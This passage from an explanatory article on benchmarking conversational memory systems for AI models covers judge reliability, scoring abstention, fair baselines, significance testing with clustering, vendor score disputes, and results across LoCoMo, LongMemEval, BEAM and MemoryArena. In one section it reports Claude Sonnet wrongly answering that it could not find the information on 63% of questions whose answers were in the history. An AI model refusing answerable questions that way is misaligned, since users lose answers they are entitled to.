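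The audit's findings are compatible with the 97.6% agreement because agreement depends on which answers the judge grades. If 100 ordinary responses include 60 that are right, 36 that are plainly wrong and 4 that are vague, a judge that grades the 96 clear ones correctly and wrongly accepts 63% of the vague ones makes two or three mistakes. It therefore agrees with experts about 97.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also used a different judge, the larger GPT-4o, and told it to reject partial answers, so it may be much better at catching vague ones, but the audit didn't test it.

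The distortion from vague answers depends on how often each system gives them, which an evaluator can estimate by reading a sample of each system's accepted answers. No real system answers every question vaguely, so the auditors go too far in concluding that score differences below 63 points can't be interpreted.

The mixture of answers also affects the agreement rate in Memora's validation. Uddin and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges and took the majority verdict, which agreed with people 88.3% of the time. They checked 100 verdicts and deliberately chose half from cases where the judges had split. Agreement was about 83% on those and 94% on unanimous verdicts. Most verdicts in the full benchmark were unanimous, so overall agreement is probably above 88.3%.

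A builder can combine both approaches by writing several kinds of response to each of a few dozen questions and reporting how often the judge gets each kind right. For the date of the operation, the set might be:

| Kind of response | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| correct, in other words | "the 26th of next month", asked in July | accept |
| correct, with the history | "it was the 12th, but they moved it to 26 August" | accept |
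| outdated | "12 August" | reject |
| both dates | "12 August or 26 August" | reject |
| vague | "later in the summer, after the hospital changed it" | reject |
| refusal | "you haven't told me the date" | reject |

### A second judge

A judge's mistakes matter more in a comparison when they affect some systems more than others. This can happen if the judge reacts differently to long answers, hedged answers or a particular style. Spencer tested for this by having DeepSeek V3.2 rescore all 8,985 answers from the main systems. The original judge, Claude Sonnet 5, came from the same family as the model that wrote the answers.

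The two judges, Claude and DeepSeek, agreed on 87.9% of answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. In 1,029 of the disagreements only Claude accepted the answer, and in 54 only DeepSeek did. DeepSeek gave scores about 8 to 12 points lower, so the two judges' scores are not comparable.

The ranking reversal between the map and the graph held when the judge changed, but a closer comparison did not. After nine weeks of history, Spencer's layered memory system scored higher than reading everything when Claude was the judge (93.2% to 88.9%), but lower when DeepSeek was (80.2% to 84.0%).

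Rescoring identifies fragile results but doesn't show which judge is right. Spencer checked about 200 of the original judge's verdicts by hand and found three errors. At that rate, the original judge would have made about 135 errors in 8,985 answers, and most of the 1,083 disagreements would be DeepSeek's mistakes. But the check was informal, and Spencer plans a blind human review of the disputed comparisons.

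Judges also change over time. AutoMem, which makes a memory system, warns that the name "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently serves. It recommends naming a dated version to reproduce results exactly.

### Scoring abstention

When a question has no answer in the history, the right response is to say so, and the reference answer may be blank. Of LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, 444 have blank references. Tanguturi found that the script in Mem0's codebase marks a response wrong whenever the reference is blank, so a system that correctly declines to answer gets the same zero as one that invents an answer. If all 1,986 questions count, the highest possible score with this script is 77.6%.

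Deleting that rule would cause the opposite fault. Programming languages generally treat blank text as part of every other text, so a test of whether the response contains the reference would pass every response when the reference is blank. Tanguturi's fix is to give credit for a refusal in those cases. AutoMem now leaves these questions out, with the comment "No more fake 100%", unless it has an LLM judge.

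Tanguturi calls the script LoCoMo's reference implementation and argues that published scores for the adversarial questions don't measure refusal at all. That claim is too broad, because the official method, as EvalScope describes it, scores refusals separately. One of Mem0's founders has said that the evaluation should exclude the adversarial questions. The script's fault matters only for scores that come from it and include those questions.

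Even a correct abstention score is misleading on its own, because a system that remembers nothing can score well by declining to answer. On BEAM, Gemini 2.0 Flash's abstention score fell only from 0.80 at 100,000 tokens to 0.75 at ten million, while its score for recalling facts fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the system declines to answer questions that have an answer.

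It also helps to count false statements separately from refusals. In Spencer's longer test, the layered system made 132 errors in 972 answers, and 124 of those errors were specific false statements. A system that searched for similar records made 263 errors, of which 165 were false statements and 98 were refusals. The layered system made false statements less often (12.8% of answers against 17.0%), but when it failed, it almost never said that it didn't know.

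## Comparing systems fairly

Two systems can score differently because one has better memory, or because it has a stronger answering model, a more helpful prompt or a more lenient judge. A fair comparison keeps the model, prompt and judge the same and changes only the memory. It also needs control runs of the same model with no memory and with the whole history, because a score of 68% means little without those scores to compare it to.

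### The runs a comparison needs

Every run in this table uses the same questions, answering model, answer prompt and judge. Only the text that accompanies the question changes.

| Run | What the model receives | What the run shows |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | the question alone | how many answers the model can guess |
| Random text | passages picked at random from the history | whether any text at all raises the score |
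| Evidence only | the evidence sessions | how well the model reads when nothing is missing |
| Full context | the whole history | whether selecting material helps |
| Recent sessions only | the latest sessions, up to the length of text the memory system supplies | whether the system does more than keep recent material |
| Simple search | the original passages most similar to the question, up to the same length | whether the system's extra processing improves on search |
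| System under test | whatever the system retrieves | the result to compare with the others |

Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, ran most of these on the 500 questions of LongMemEval's shorter setting, using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. The model scored 2.2% with no memory and 3.2% with random text, so the questions require the history. It scored 47.2% with simple search and 49.8% with full context, a difference that chance could easily explain. If a memory system scored 55% on this test, simple search could therefore achieve most of the same score.

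The recent-sessions run matters when users tend to ask about the past few days. Spencer gave a model only the latest material, limited to the average amount that the layered memory system supplied on short histories. The model's accuracy collapsed on both short and long histories, so the memory system was doing more than keeping recent messages.

All the runs must also cover the same questions. Wang reports 42.0% for a model that keeps its own notes, against 47.2% for simple search. But the note-keeping model answered only the first 100 questions, of which 70 require a fact from one session and 30 require combining several sessions. Simple search scored 75.7% and 24.1% on those two types, so it would get about 60% on the same mix. The notes were therefore probably about 18 points worse than search, not the 5 points that the reported scores suggest.

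Developers can easily make simple search look weak by giving it too little text. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested it on LoCoMo with one or two retrieved passages, and the best version scored 61.0%, against 66.9% for Mem0. They avoided three or more passages because these would cover the whole conversation of about 26,000 tokens. Three of their longest passages, at 8,192 tokens each, would nearly do so, but the best version used passages of 256 tokens, so the model received about 512 tokens from search and 1,764 from Mem0. Adding the second passage had raised the score by 11 points. Seven passages would have given the model about as much text as Mem0 did, but they didn't test that.

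A stronger version of search is hard to beat. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple baseline called BRIDGE. It writes a note on each block of conversation, searches the notes and the original text, and shows the model the ten best blocks in date order. On LongMemEval, BRIDGE scored 1.4 points below a leading memory system, within the margin of error. On EverMemBench, it beat the best published memory system by about 6 points, but with Gemini 3 Flash it was 7 points behind full context.

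BRIDGE also scored 0.370 on BEAM's shortest conversations, against 0.345 for a memory system called LIGHT. That lead comes entirely from questions about the order of events, which Liu and colleagues scored by a different method from the one used for LIGHT. Without those questions, LIGHT leads by 0.375 to 0.360. Liu and colleagues took the other systems' scores from published papers, so prompts and the amount of retrieved text differ too. They sensibly claim only that BRIDGE is about as good.

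### Full context against Mem0

Pakhomov and colleagues compared full context with Mem0 on histories of up to 300 conversations. Their headline scores were 70–82% for full context and 30–45% for Mem0, but the gap varies a lot with the kind of question.

| Questions | Full context | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| User facts, shortest histories | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| User facts in one message, 300 conversations | 84% | 61% |
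| Preferences, all lengths | 77–90% | 30–45% |
| Implicit connections, all lengths | 63–82% | 25–45% |

The paper's abstract presents the headline figures as results for questions with evidence in several messages, but they look more like the figures for preferences and implicit connections. For plain facts, Mem0 was 15 to 25 points behind. The result is also better evidence about Mem0 than about retrieval in general, because in the UTILMEM results described earlier, a search over the original messages scored 59 while Mem0 scored 17.

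Pakhomov and colleagues recommend full context for a user's first 30 conversations, consider it workable up to 150, and recommend retrieval or a mixed method after that. Elsewhere, their paper puts the first limit at 30 to 50 conversations and makes Mem0 the default between 50 and 100. These limits are judgments about cost and delay, as Mem0 doesn't become more accurate at any of these points. At 300 conversations, a full-context response cost up to $0.09 and took 23 seconds, while a response with Mem0 cost about $0.001 and took 3 to 7 seconds.

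These limits depend on the models and prices of 2025. At 300 conversations, a response cost $0.068 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.0185 from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Pro was only 2.3 points more accurate on implicit connections. If cost grows in proportion to length, Flash can read 300 conversations for the price of about 80 with Pro. A tenfold fall in prices would raise a limit of 150 conversations to 1,500, if the history fits in the context window and users will wait for the answer. Developers should therefore calculate the switch point from current prices and measured delays.

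In one mixed method, a model read the history in blocks of ten conversations and extracted what was relevant, then a second call answered from the extracts. At 300 conversations, this method scored 70.8% on implicit connections with one evidence message, compared with 63.5% for full context. With two evidence messages, it scored 57.7%, compared with 65.5% for full context.

### Mem0 and Zep test each other

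The paper that introduced Mem0 also reports results for Zep, a competing product that stores facts in a graph with the dates when they were true. On LoCoMo, giving the model the full conversation as context scored 72.9%, Mem0's graph version 68.4%, its basic version 66.9% and Zep 66.0%. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, suggest reporting a memory system's score minus the full-context score, which they call the context saturation gap. The gap for Mem0's graph version is −4.5 points, so the model did better on this benchmark with the full conversation than with Mem0.

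Chhikara and colleagues defend Mem0 on speed and cost. With full context, 95% of responses arrived within 17.1 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for basic Mem0, which gave the model only 7% as much text. These are reasonable grounds for using Mem0 in a product, even though full context was more accurate.

In its blog post *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep disputes its score, alleging that Mem0's team made three mistakes in setting up Zep's product. Zep says the team labelled both speakers as the user, put dates in the message text instead of the date field, and ran searches one after another. The third would affect only speed. With its own set-up, Zep reports 75.1%. According to Atlan, a software vendor, Zep had first claimed 84%, which Mem0 recalculated as 58.4%, objecting to how Zep had treated the adversarial questions. Zep acknowledges that it miscalculated its earlier score. By then,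 the two companies had published four scores for the same product on the same benchmark, ranging from 58% to 84%.

Both companies have since reported much higher scores. In 2026, Mem0 reported 91.6% for itself on LoCoMo and quoted 80–83% for Zep. A later page, Zep's *Agent memory built for production*, lists 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0. Zep says the prompts and judge were the same, but its accuracy and token figures for Mem0 are exactly those Mem0 had published, so Zep probably didn't run Mem0 itself. Zep's score is also higher than the 93.6% that a perfect system would get with LoCoMo's faulty answer key.

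On LongMemEval, Mem0 claims a lead over Zep of 93.4% to 71.2% but concedes that the conditions weren't identical. The 71.2% comes from a run with GPT-4o. Zep now reports 90.2% for itself and 90.4% for Mem0, which is effectively a tie.

Outsiders have had trouble reproducing these numbers. penfieldlabs cites public reports of failed attempts with Mem0 and another system, EverMemOS, and of a scoring discrepancy with Zep. The makers of Hebb Mind, a rival memory system, say they couldn't reproduce Mem0's 91.6% with Mem0's public test code, though they used a different judge model. Memori Labs, a third vendor, measured 87.5% for full context, 82.0% for its own product, 79.1% for Zep and 62.5% for Mem0. Each of these companies' own products came first among the memory systems in its LoCoMo comparison. But Mem0's own researchers, Memori Labs, and Pakhomov and colleagues all found that full context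 beats Mem0. Mem0's 2026 page has no full-context score from the same run, so it doesn't show whether the newer version now matches full context.

A rival's product can also fail for technical reasons unrelated to memory. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) describes a test that involved storing up to 216,751 tokens at a time, but Mem0's service rejects anything over 100,000, so the researchers had to shorten the texts before they could measure recall. Chhikara and colleagues noticed that Zep answered poorly just after they had loaded the conversations and much better several hours later. Testers can prevent many of these disputes by sending each vendor the planned set-up before the run and counting technical failures separately from wrong answers. They should also publish what penfieldlabs ask for: how each system took in the history, the embedding model, the answer prompt, the judge and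 its prompt, the number of runs, and the spread of their scores.

### Margins of error and clustering

Even with identical set-ups, a lead may be luck. If a system answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±18 points on LongMemEval's 30 preference questions and ±4.4 points on all 500 questions.

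To compare scores p₁ and p₂ from two systems that each answered n questions, an evaluator can divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant if z is above 1.96. On LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, full context scores 73% and Mem0's best version scores 68%, which gives z = 0.05 / 0.0164, or about 3.0. If the systems were equally good, a gap that large would occur fewer than three times in a thousand, so full context's lead seems decisive.

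But the 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations. If one of these contains dates that a system tends to misread, many of its 154 or so questions go wrong together. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it by the within-conversation correlation ρ, which is 0 if results within a conversation are no more alike than results from different ones. With m questions per conversation, the effective number of independent questions is n / D, where

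D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and z falls by a factor of √D.

| ρ | D | Effective number of questions | z for 68% against 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,540 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 609 | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 4.1 | 379 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 178 | 1.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.02 halves z and makes the lead inconclusive. That value is only an illustration, but published results allow a rough estimate of the real one. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) reports that its system's accuracy ranged from 56.4% to 73.2% across LoCoMo's ten conversations. That is a range of 16.8 points, whereas chance alone would produce roughly 11. The excess suggests a ρ of a little under 0.01, which would put z close to the threshold, but ten conversations are too few for a precise estimate.

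Writing more questions about the same conversations helps less and less. With ρ = 0.02, ten conversations can never give more information than 10 / 0.02 = 500 independent questions, however many the designer writes, but adding conversations raises that limit.

### Paired tests and repeated runs

The formula for z treats the two systems as if they had answered different questions. When they answer the same ones, a paired test is usually more sensitive, because it ignores the questions that both get right or both get wrong. The usual choice is McNemar's test. If only system A is right on b questions and only system B is right on c,

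z ≈ (b − c) / √(b + c).

Edogun and colleagues compared a memory of extracted facts with simple search. On LoCoMo's four usual categories, the memory scored 71.4% and search 64.6%. Only one of the two was right on 371 of the 1,539 questions, the memory on 238 and search on 133. The paired formula gives z = (238 − 133) / √371, or about 5.5, while the unpaired formula gives about 4.1.

To keep conditions equal, both systems answered each question back to back, and the judge didn't know which system had written each answer. The memory was also read-only during the test. It normally strengthens every fact it retrieves, so question 900 would otherwise have been answered from a memory altered by the previous 899.

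Search scored 14.6 points higher than the memory on the adversarial questions, so including them cut the memory's lead to 2.0 points, which is not significant. This part of the result is doubtful because nearly all of those questions have a blank reference answer in LoCoMo's release, yet Edogun and colleagues describe the references as ordinary statements. They may have scored the systems against the false answers that the dataset supplies as bait. If so, the memory did better on these questions, because its answers matched the false ones less often.

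McNemar's test still treats questions as independent, so it doesn't deal with clustering. One solution is to bootstrap by conversation:

1. Draw ten conversations at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keep all the questions that belong to each.
2. Calculate the difference between the two systems on this set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it includes zero, the lead may be chance.

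With so few conversations, the range tends to be somewhat too narrow. A simpler check is to count the conversations in which each system leads, as Spencer did with users. If neither system is better, the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one is about 0.02, and the probability of one at least as uneven as eight to two is about 0.11.

How certain a lead looks depends on what you resample. Liu and colleagues resampled individual questions, which suits LongMemEval because each question has its own history. EverMemBench has 2,400 questions about only five projects, so resampling questions makes BRIDGE's 6-point lead there look more certain than it is. Even if BRIDGE led on all five projects, a test that counted the projects it won would fall just short of significance.

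An evaluator can also work out in advance how large a lead the test can detect. Edogun and colleagues calculate that if two systems disagree on a quarter of the questions, the smallest significant lead is 9.4 points with 108 questions, 5.5 with 322 and 2.2 with 1,985. A real lead of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the real lead has to be about 1.4 times as large. Clustering increases all of these minimum leads.

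Repeated runs measure how much a score varies when a system is tested again on the same conversations. Chhikara and colleagues ran each method ten times on ten conversations and report 68.44% ± 0.17 for Mem0's graph version and 72.90% ± 0.19 for full context. The margin for the choice of questions is more than ten times as large, at about ±2.3 points, even before accounting for clustering. Repeating a run is still worthwhile, because models can give different answers to identical requests. Some repeats should rebuild the memory from the beginning, since a system may store different facts each time. Evaluators should average the runs for each question before comparing systems, because counting three runs of 500 questions as 1,500 questions would make the margin too small.

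### Rankings that change with the model

A well-run comparison with one answering model may not hold for another. Wang compared simple search with full context on LongMemEval using three models:

| Answering model | Questions | Simple search | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% |

The rows cover different numbers of questions, but this doesn't explain why Gemini scored higher with full context. On 88 of the first 100 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.4% with search and 60.2% with full context. Sonnet's low score comes mostly from refusals. On 63% of the questions, its answer was that it couldn't find the information, although the history contained it. A different prompt might have prevented some of these refusals, and newer models may not have the problem. Still, if a paper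 had used only one of the three models, its conclusion would have depended on which one.

The embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can search by meaning, can also change which system scores higher. Wang replaced a small free one, MiniLM, with one from OpenAI and changed nothing else. Simple search's score rose from 47.2% to 53.4%. On the 88 questions for which Mem0 produced valid results, Mem0 scored 72.7%, ahead of search with MiniLM (61.4%) but about level with search using OpenAI's model (73.9%). Mem0 needed about two hours and over 1,000 language model calls to process each history, while search needed about a minute and no such calls. The 88 questions include none about time or updated facts, where extracting facts might help most, so Wang doesn't rule out that Mem0 is sometimes worth the extra time and model calls.

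*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* shows how far scores can fall with a weaker model. Jiang and colleagues tested two memory systems on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini and then with the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B. Nemori fell from 0.781 to 0.447 and SimpleMem from 0.289 to 0.102. One cause was that the smaller model made more errors in the strict format that memory systems require for their records. Nemori stayed well ahead of SimpleMem with both models, although Spencer cites the paper as evidence that rankings are fragile. A ranking did change when Jiang and colleagues switched the judge's prompt. MAGMA, a system by some of the same researchers, scored above Nemori with the prompt from MAGMA's paper but below it with the prompt from Nemori's.

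*Memory Tax* (2026) separates the model that builds the memory from the model that answers. With the stored memory unchanged, switching the answering model changed the scores of many memory systems more than those of simple search.

Some rankings of memory methods stay the same when the model changes. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 memory methods with three open models. A graph linking people, things and passages came first on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval with all three. On other tests, such as learning a new task from examples, the winner changed with the model. Most developers have never checked whether changing the model affects how their own systems rank. Of 52 memory systems that Huang and colleagues surveyed, 81% used GPT models as their main answering model. Wang recommends testing with at least two model families and reporting whether the ranking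 stays the same.

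## How current systems score

Scores above 90% are now common on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval's shorter setting, at least when a system's maker runs the test. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo for its authors' own product. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) reports 92.6% on LongMemEval and 78.3% on LoCoMo, also for its author's own system. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares six set-ups, including its authors' own prototype, MilaMem, under identical conditions and reports much lower LongMemEval scores. Huang and colleagues tested only other people's methods, with small open models.

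| Date | System | Answering model | Judge | Who ran the test | LongMemEval, shorter setting | LoCoMo | BEAM, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2026 | Agent Zero Memory | GPT-5.5 (Claude Sonnet 5 on LoCoMo) | "official" LLM judge | its maker | 95.6% | 93.6% | – |
| Aug 2026 | graph of entities and passages | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-4o-mini | Huang and colleagues | 66.7% | 71.9% | – |
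| Oct 2026 | MemStrata | Qwen 3.8 27B | GPT-5.5 | its maker | 92.6% | 78.3% | 0.74 |
| Oct 2026 | full history, no memory system | Qwen 3.8 27B | GPT-5.5 | MemStrata's maker | 92.8% | – | – |
| Oct 2026 | Letta | Qwen 3.8 27B | GPT-5.5 | MemStrata's maker | 87.6% | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | MilaMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini | its maker | 73.2% | 81.6% | 57.3% |
| Nov 2026 | HippoRAG 2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini | MilaMem's maker | 71.2% | 89.4% | 59.7% |
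| Nov 2026 | Mem0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini | MilaMem's maker | 71.0% | 81.2% | 44.9% |
| Nov 2026 | Letta | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini | MilaMem's maker | 54.6% | 74.2% | 45.9% |
| Nov 2026 | latest 120,000 tokens or so | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini | MilaMem's maker | 51.0% | 93.8% | 29.9% |
| *History: 2024* | full history, with notes | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | LongMemEval's makers | 64.0% | – | – |
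| *History: 2025* | LIGHT | Llama 4 Maverick | an LLM judge | its makers, who also made BEAM | – | – | 0.34 |

LoCoMo scored answers by word overlap, so its first results don't belong in this table. The 2025 Mem0 paper reported an early judged score of 72.9% for reading the whole conversation. In the BEAM column, decimals are average marks on the rubric, while percentages are the share of answers that earned at least half the marks. MemStrata's BEAM score covers only 300 questions. The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study.

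### Two benchmarks near their limits

LoCoMo's faulty answer key sets a ceiling of about 93.6%, which Agent Zero Memory's score matches. Goel and colleagues scored slightly higher (93.8%) without a memory system, by putting the conversation in the model's context. LoCoMo can still identify systems that lose facts, such as Letta, which scored 74%, but it can't rank systems that score above 90%.

LoCoMo's answer key may lead graders to reject more good answers than the audit suggests. Yadav had GPT-5.5 mark the same LoCoMo answers twice. 78.3% passed when it compared them with the key, and 90.9% passed when it first checked the key against the conversation, a net gain of 195 answers. That is about twice the number of errors in the audit, which would make sense if many of the key's answers are incomplete rather than false. On LongMemEval, the same change led to only 12 more of the 500 answers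 passing. However, Yadav's product benefits from the more generous method, and nobody has compared the two methods with human marking.

The histories in LongMemEval's shorter setting now fit easily in a context window. Qwen 3.8 27B, which Yadav ran locally, answered 464 of the 500 questions correctly from the full history and 463 from MemStrata's selection, which was about a fifth as long. The selection greatly reduces how much the model has to read, but when it scores about the same as the full history, the benchmark can't show that one good memory system is better than another.

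The top systems' scores are also very close. Zhu and Wu claim a new record by 0.73 points, or about four questions in 500. When Yadav repeated identical requests, 1.5–2.3% of the verdicts changed, which would be 8 to 12 questions in 500.

Zhu and Wu tested eight answering models on LongMemEval, and all scored between 92.2% and 95.6%. They conclude that answer quality depends on the memory, not the model. It is just as likely that the questions are too easy to separate eight strong models. In their LoCoMo runs, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 81.1%, more than 12 points below the best model.

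LongMemEval still separates systems when the reader is weaker. Goel and colleagues turned off GPT-5.6 Luna's extended reasoning, and its scores ranged from 51% when it was given the latest 120,000 tokens of the history to 73% with MilaMem. Qwen, with extended reasoning on, scored 93% from the full history. Prompts and judges also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The top three systems in Goel and colleagues' test are 2.2 points apart, which is within the margin of error.

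Developers have been slow to adopt newer benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that LoCoMo and LongMemEval account for 62% of benchmark use across 52 memory systems. In November, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) still used LoCoMo, LongMemEval's shorter setting and BEAM's shortest conversations, all of which fit in a current model's context window.

### Search that finds half the answer

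Most of the evidence suggests that the remaining errors on LongMemEval come from search. One of its questions asks how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. The user mentions in one session that they ordered it on 5 February, and in another that it arrived on 10 February. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search for similar text returned the order and several other messages about photography, but not the arrival. The model then gave an answer about selling an old tripod.

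Li and colleagues compared five search methods using the same answering model, judge, and store of all the original messages, so storage can't explain the differences in scores. The four methods adapted from existing memory systems got 69–72% of the answers right, and the researchers' own method got 82%. Their method lists the separate facts that a question needs, picks messages that cover them, and then keeps searching for new material.

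A language model also judged whether the retrieved messages were enough to answer the question. The search adapted from A-Mem found at least one message marked as containing the answer for 82% of questions, but its results were judged sufficient for only 38%. The best method's results were judged sufficient for 65%. These sufficiency rates are probably too low, because the search adapted from A-Mem led to correct answers on 69% of questions. But the gap between finding something relevant and finding everything necessary is large enough that some error by the judge would not eliminate it.

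*EvalMem* (2026) traces failures on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a third dataset to stages of the memory system, and also finds that retrieval is the most common cause. This held when each system used its own embedding model instead of a shared one, though the switch changed some systems' accuracy by up to 6.8 points.

Yadav's run on LongMemEval's longer setting fits this pattern. The questions were the same, but the histories were about 14 times as long, and MemStrata could show the model only about 1.6% of each history. It answered 427 of 500 questions correctly (85.4%), at least 7 points below its score on the shorter setting. Most of the losses were on questions about time or about several sessions. MemStrata keeps the original text, so the losses probably came from its search missing some of the evidence.

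### BEAM from 100,000 to ten million tokens

BEAM shows how scores change over a much wider range of lengths. Goel and colleagues stopped at a million tokens, so this table uses the 2025 results of Tavakoli and colleagues, averaged over their four models. Search gives the model the five exchanges most similar to the question. LIGHT, Tavakoli and colleagues' own system, also gives it recent messages and a running set of notes.

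| What the model received | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much of the conversation as fit | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Search | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LIGHT | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Lengthening the conversation, up to a million tokens, barely lowers a search-based system's score. Goel and colleagues found the same with a newer model. HippoRAG 2, which retrieves whole passages through a graph, scored 61% at 100,000 tokens and 60% at a million. When the model was given only recent text, the score fell from 51% to 30% over the same range. This is a simple storage failure, because that set-up discards everything older.

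At ten million tokens, all three methods do worse. Of the four models reading the conversation directly, three could hold about a tenth of it and the fourth much less, which is enough to explain their drop. But search had access to the whole conversation and still fell from 0.29 to 0.22. The most likely cause is that search has more trouble picking out the right messages, because with ten times as many messages about one storyline, many more of them resemble the question. Removing the search component from LIGHT made almost no difference at 100,000 tokens but lowered its score by 8.5% at ten million.

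The size of the drop is uncertain because only ten of BEAM's conversations are that long, and their content differs from that of the shorter ones. Harder questions could account for some of the drop.

Models also fail for reasons unrelated to conversation length. When a user had made two incompatible statements, no model scored above 0.05 at 100,000 tokens with any of the three methods. The three models with million-token windows had both statements in context when they read the conversation directly, so they failed to use information they had. Newer models may be better at pointing out contradictions, but GPT-5.6 Luna, without extended reasoning, still failed about half of all BEAM questions at 100,000 tokens with nearly the whole conversation in its context.

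### Putting changes in order

MemOps includes questions about how a fact changed over time. For example, if the hospital moves the father's operation from 12 to 26 August and then to 2 September, the user might ask for each date and when it changed. Hao and colleagues ask each question in two conditions. In one, the model reads only the evidence conversation, about 2,600 tokens. In the other, they scatter the same evidence through a history of about 61,000 tokens, with distractors. For comparison, the last two columns show scores on questions where the model must pick the right value from several tempting candidates.

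| Model | Order of changes, evidence only | Order of changes, full history | Right value, evidence only | Right value, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.7% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 91.5% | 41.5% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.5% | 41.5% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.6% | 46.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 39.0% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 20.7% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
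| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4% | 30.5% | 93.8% | 96.6% |

There are probably only 82 questions about the order of changes, since every score on them is a multiple of 1/82. With 82 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, but every model's drop is far larger.

These models had the whole history in context, so no information was missing from storage, and they could handle the reasoning when given only the evidence. They struggled to collect every change from a long text. Missing one change makes the sequence wrong, whereas a model can often pick the right value from a single message. The models also did worse at identifying which messages had changed a fact, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 86% to 59%. This suggests that the errors come more from searching the context window than from a lack of reasoning ability.

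For systems outside the context window, the unit of retrieval greatly affects scores. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, keyword search over the same text scored 7% on the order of changes when it returned single turns and 55% when it returned whole sessions. Mem0 scored 9%, but for a different reason. Hao and colleagues found that it usually reached the right session, but the short facts it had extracted had lost details and their order, which is a storage failure. MemOS, which keeps longer passages close to the original wording, scored 44%. The researchers work with the company that makes MemOS, although their plain session search scored higher.

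Systems do even worse when a changed fact affects other facts. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a user changes a fact that other facts depend on, and the assistant must then give the updated answer for those too. The best systems did this for 6 of 164 requests. The set-up that keeps recent text word for word did it once, so poor storage can't be the main cause. Some of the failures may come from the marking, which counts an answer as wrong if it gives both the old and the new version.

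### When later tasks depend on earlier ones

MemoryArena, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, introduced, tests whether an agent can act on what happened in earlier sessions. An agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. The 701 tasks have about seven dependent steps each:

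- 150 shopping tasks, each with six purchases that have to be compatible;
- 270 group trips, in which each new traveller's wishes refer to earlier travellers' plans;
- 221 web searches that add one condition at a time;
- 60 derivations from mathematics and physics papers, split into steps.

He et al. tested four models that kept the history in context, and nine memory or search systems that all used GPT-5-mini. Average success was between 9% and 20%, and no system completed a single group trip. These averages overstate performance because they give the 20 physics problems as much total weight as the 270 trips. If every task counts equally, the best system, a keyword search, completed about 11% of the tasks.

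Success on a whole task is a strict measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the individual purchases right but completed only 12% of the shopping tasks. Even if each of the six purchases in a task had an independent 79% chance of success, the model would complete only about 24% of the tasks (0.79⁶).

He et al. contrast these results with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, but their main experiments don't include LoCoMo, so the comparison relies on other people's results. MemoryArena also requires planning, shopping and mathematics, so a system with perfect memory could still fail. An evidence-only run, with the necessary facts from earlier sessions written into each task, would show how often that happens.

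On shopping and travel tasks, GPT-5-mini did no better with a memory or search system than with the full history in context, where it completed 1% of the shopping tasks and no trips. The full history included the earlier choices, so the main problem was using them. On web searches, where one session can exceed 120,000 tokens, keyword search raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 6% to 28%, so finding the right material was part of the difficulty. He and colleagues also report cases in which agents failed to remember something and cases in which they failed to use what they had seen.

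### From chat to records of web work

LongMemEval-V2, by Wu and colleagues, replaces chat with records of software agents working on shopping, forum and office websites. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would have learned there. Some are about how a page is laid out or which steps complete a task. Others describe a recurring problem on one site, or contain an assumption that is true of other sites but not this one. The histories contain 25 million tokens in the smaller version and 115 million in the larger, far more than the tested models could read at once.

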